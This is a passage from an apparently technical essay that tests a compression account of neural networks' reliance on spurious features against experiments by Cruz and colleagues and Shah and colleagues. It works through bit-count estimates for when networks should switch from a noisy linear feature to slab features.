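When the two features always occurred together in training, models tended to do better on prompts that separated them if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. Cruz and colleagues then added training prompts that had the spurious feature without the target. With the easiest target, the model responded correctly to new prompts of this kind without having trained on any. With three harder targets, it did so only when these prompts made up about 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data.

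The switching formula predicts this, because counterexamples increase the spurious rule's loss per example, which helps offset the added difficulty of a harder target. But the models often failed on prompts that had the target without the spurious feature, a combination absent from training, so they had not always learned the target itself. The researchers also excluded runs that did poorly on prompts with neither feature.

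### Does the noisy linear feature contradict the account?

Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a linear feature that was 95% accurate, even though each slab feature was 100% accurate. The compression account predicts that the networks would switch to a slab feature with enough training data, so this result contradicts the account only if they had enough.

A good model based on the linear feature can recognise the 10% of examples where it is uninformative, so it wastes 1 bit on each of them and almost nothing on the rest, an average of 0.1 bits per example. A slab wastes nothing. If learning a slab costs $\Delta L$ bits more than learning the linear feature, the switching point is

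$$N^* = \frac{\Delta L}{0.1} = 10\,\Delta L.$$

Shah and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples, so relying on the linear feature wasted about 4,000 bits in total. The networks partly memorised the ambiguous labels, but this does not reduce the total, because storing a random label in the model takes about as many bits as transmitting it.

The earlier count of 16 bits per number makes a slab's description only 80 bits longer. That would put the switch at about 800 examples, so the count does not describe these networks. Prequential coding could give a much larger difference. If a network trained on slabs alone would guess its first 5,000 labels before finding the rule, the slab takes about 5,000 bits to encode, and the predicted switch is at roughly 50,000 examples, beyond the end of the training set. If the network needed only 2,000 labels, it should have switched at about 20,000 examples,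 and the result would contradict the account.

Shah and colleagues report that 40,000 examples are enough to learn the slabs alone, but they don't report the minimum number needed. In a related data set with 20 features and wider gaps between the 7-slab bands, 6,000 examples were enough. The 50-feature version is probably harder, so it is plausible that a slab requires more than 4,000 bits, though nobody has established this. The networks' continued use of the linear feature therefore doesn't refute the compression account. But if the account is right, a slab must require at least 4,000 more bits than the linear feature in these networks.

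Their experiment with 50% noise could give a stricter bound. The linear feature required 0.5 extra bits per example, and the networks still relied on it. Shah and colleagues did not state the size of that training set, but if it had more than 8,000 examples, a slab would have to require more than 4,000 extra bits there too.

A larger training set could show whether compression or crowding out better explains why the networks ignore the slabs. Since 40,000 examples are enough to learn the slabs alone, their prequential code length should be at most about 40,000 bits, unless the network's early predictions are worse than guessing. The compression account therefore predicts that, at 10% noise, the networks should switch to the slabs by 400,000 examples. If they still ignored the slabs after training on a million, that account would be wrong for this task, and crowding out would be the better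 explanation. A switch would be less decisive, because crowding out could also allow one. A network finds it harder to memorise 100,000 ambiguous labels than 4,000, and the examples it can't memorise would keep providing a gradient towards the slabs.
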